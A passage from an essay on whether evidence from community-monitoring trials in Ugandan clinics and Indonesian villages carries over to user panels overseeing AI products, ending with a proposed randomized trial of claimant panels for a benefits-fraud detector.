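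Their other explanations account better for why residents put no extra pressure on staff in 2014 than for why the 2004 trial succeeded. Residents in 2014 had no way to punish a nurse who stayed at home, and staff could blame the government for missing drugs, but residents in 2004 couldn't dismiss anyone either. Fewer than 20 percent of households in the 2014 trial had heard of the meetings, but the 2004 meetings had directly reached only about 6 percent of households.

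Staff may instead have been responding to local government officials, who had the authority to discipline them. The improvement in care was nearly twice as large where officials came to the meetings. However, the researchers didn't randomize which meetings officials attended, so the officials may have gone to places that were already likely to improve.

### What carries over to AI panels

A Ugandan clinic in the first trial served about 2,500 households. Its patients could see whether the nurse had come to work, and the nurse could fix the problem by coming. The users of a global AI model are scattered across the world and can't see how it answers anyone else, and most will never deal with the company whose staff can change it. The size of an effect in a village or clinic is therefore almost no guide to how much a user council would change a chatbot.

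Some of the mechanisms probably carry over. The most direct parallel is with the information sheets, because AI companies also write messages for people in difficult situations. Teenagers who rewrite a parental alert are doing much the same job as the veterans who edited a leaflet. It is reasonable to expect their changes to make the alert modestly easier to understand, but the trials give no reason to think that the teenagers would make the underlying model safer.

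The Ugandan report cards are relevant to what information a panel is allowed to see. Claimants who don't know a fraud detector's error rates may spend their meetings asking for more caseworkers, which the benefits office can't afford. If they learn that most flagged claims are honest, they can ask the office to raise the cut-off for flagging, which it could do the same week. The later Ugandan trial also gave people figures but had little effect, so information is probably necessary but not sufficient for this kind of panel.

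The trials also show that participation can raise satisfaction even when outcomes change little. Indonesian villagers were happier although the projects were much the same, and Ugandan patients were more satisfied with care that made them no healthier. A panel's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an AI product has become safer.

A city's fraud detector resembles the clinic more than a chatbot does, because the claimants live in one place and a local office makes the decisions, although each claimant sees only her own result unless the office publishes the rest. If 40 benefits offices planned to use the same software, researchers could randomly choose 20 to set up claimant panels with access to error rates, and a year later compare wrongful payment suspensions at those offices with the other 20. Each office would need to control its own settings, such as the cut-off. Raffler and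 colleagues left out health centres less than 2.5 kilometres apart, partly to stop the programme's effects from spreading to the comparison group. Distance wouldn't prevent that with a shared AI model, because if one panel persuaded the supplier to fix the model itself, all 40 offices would get the fix.
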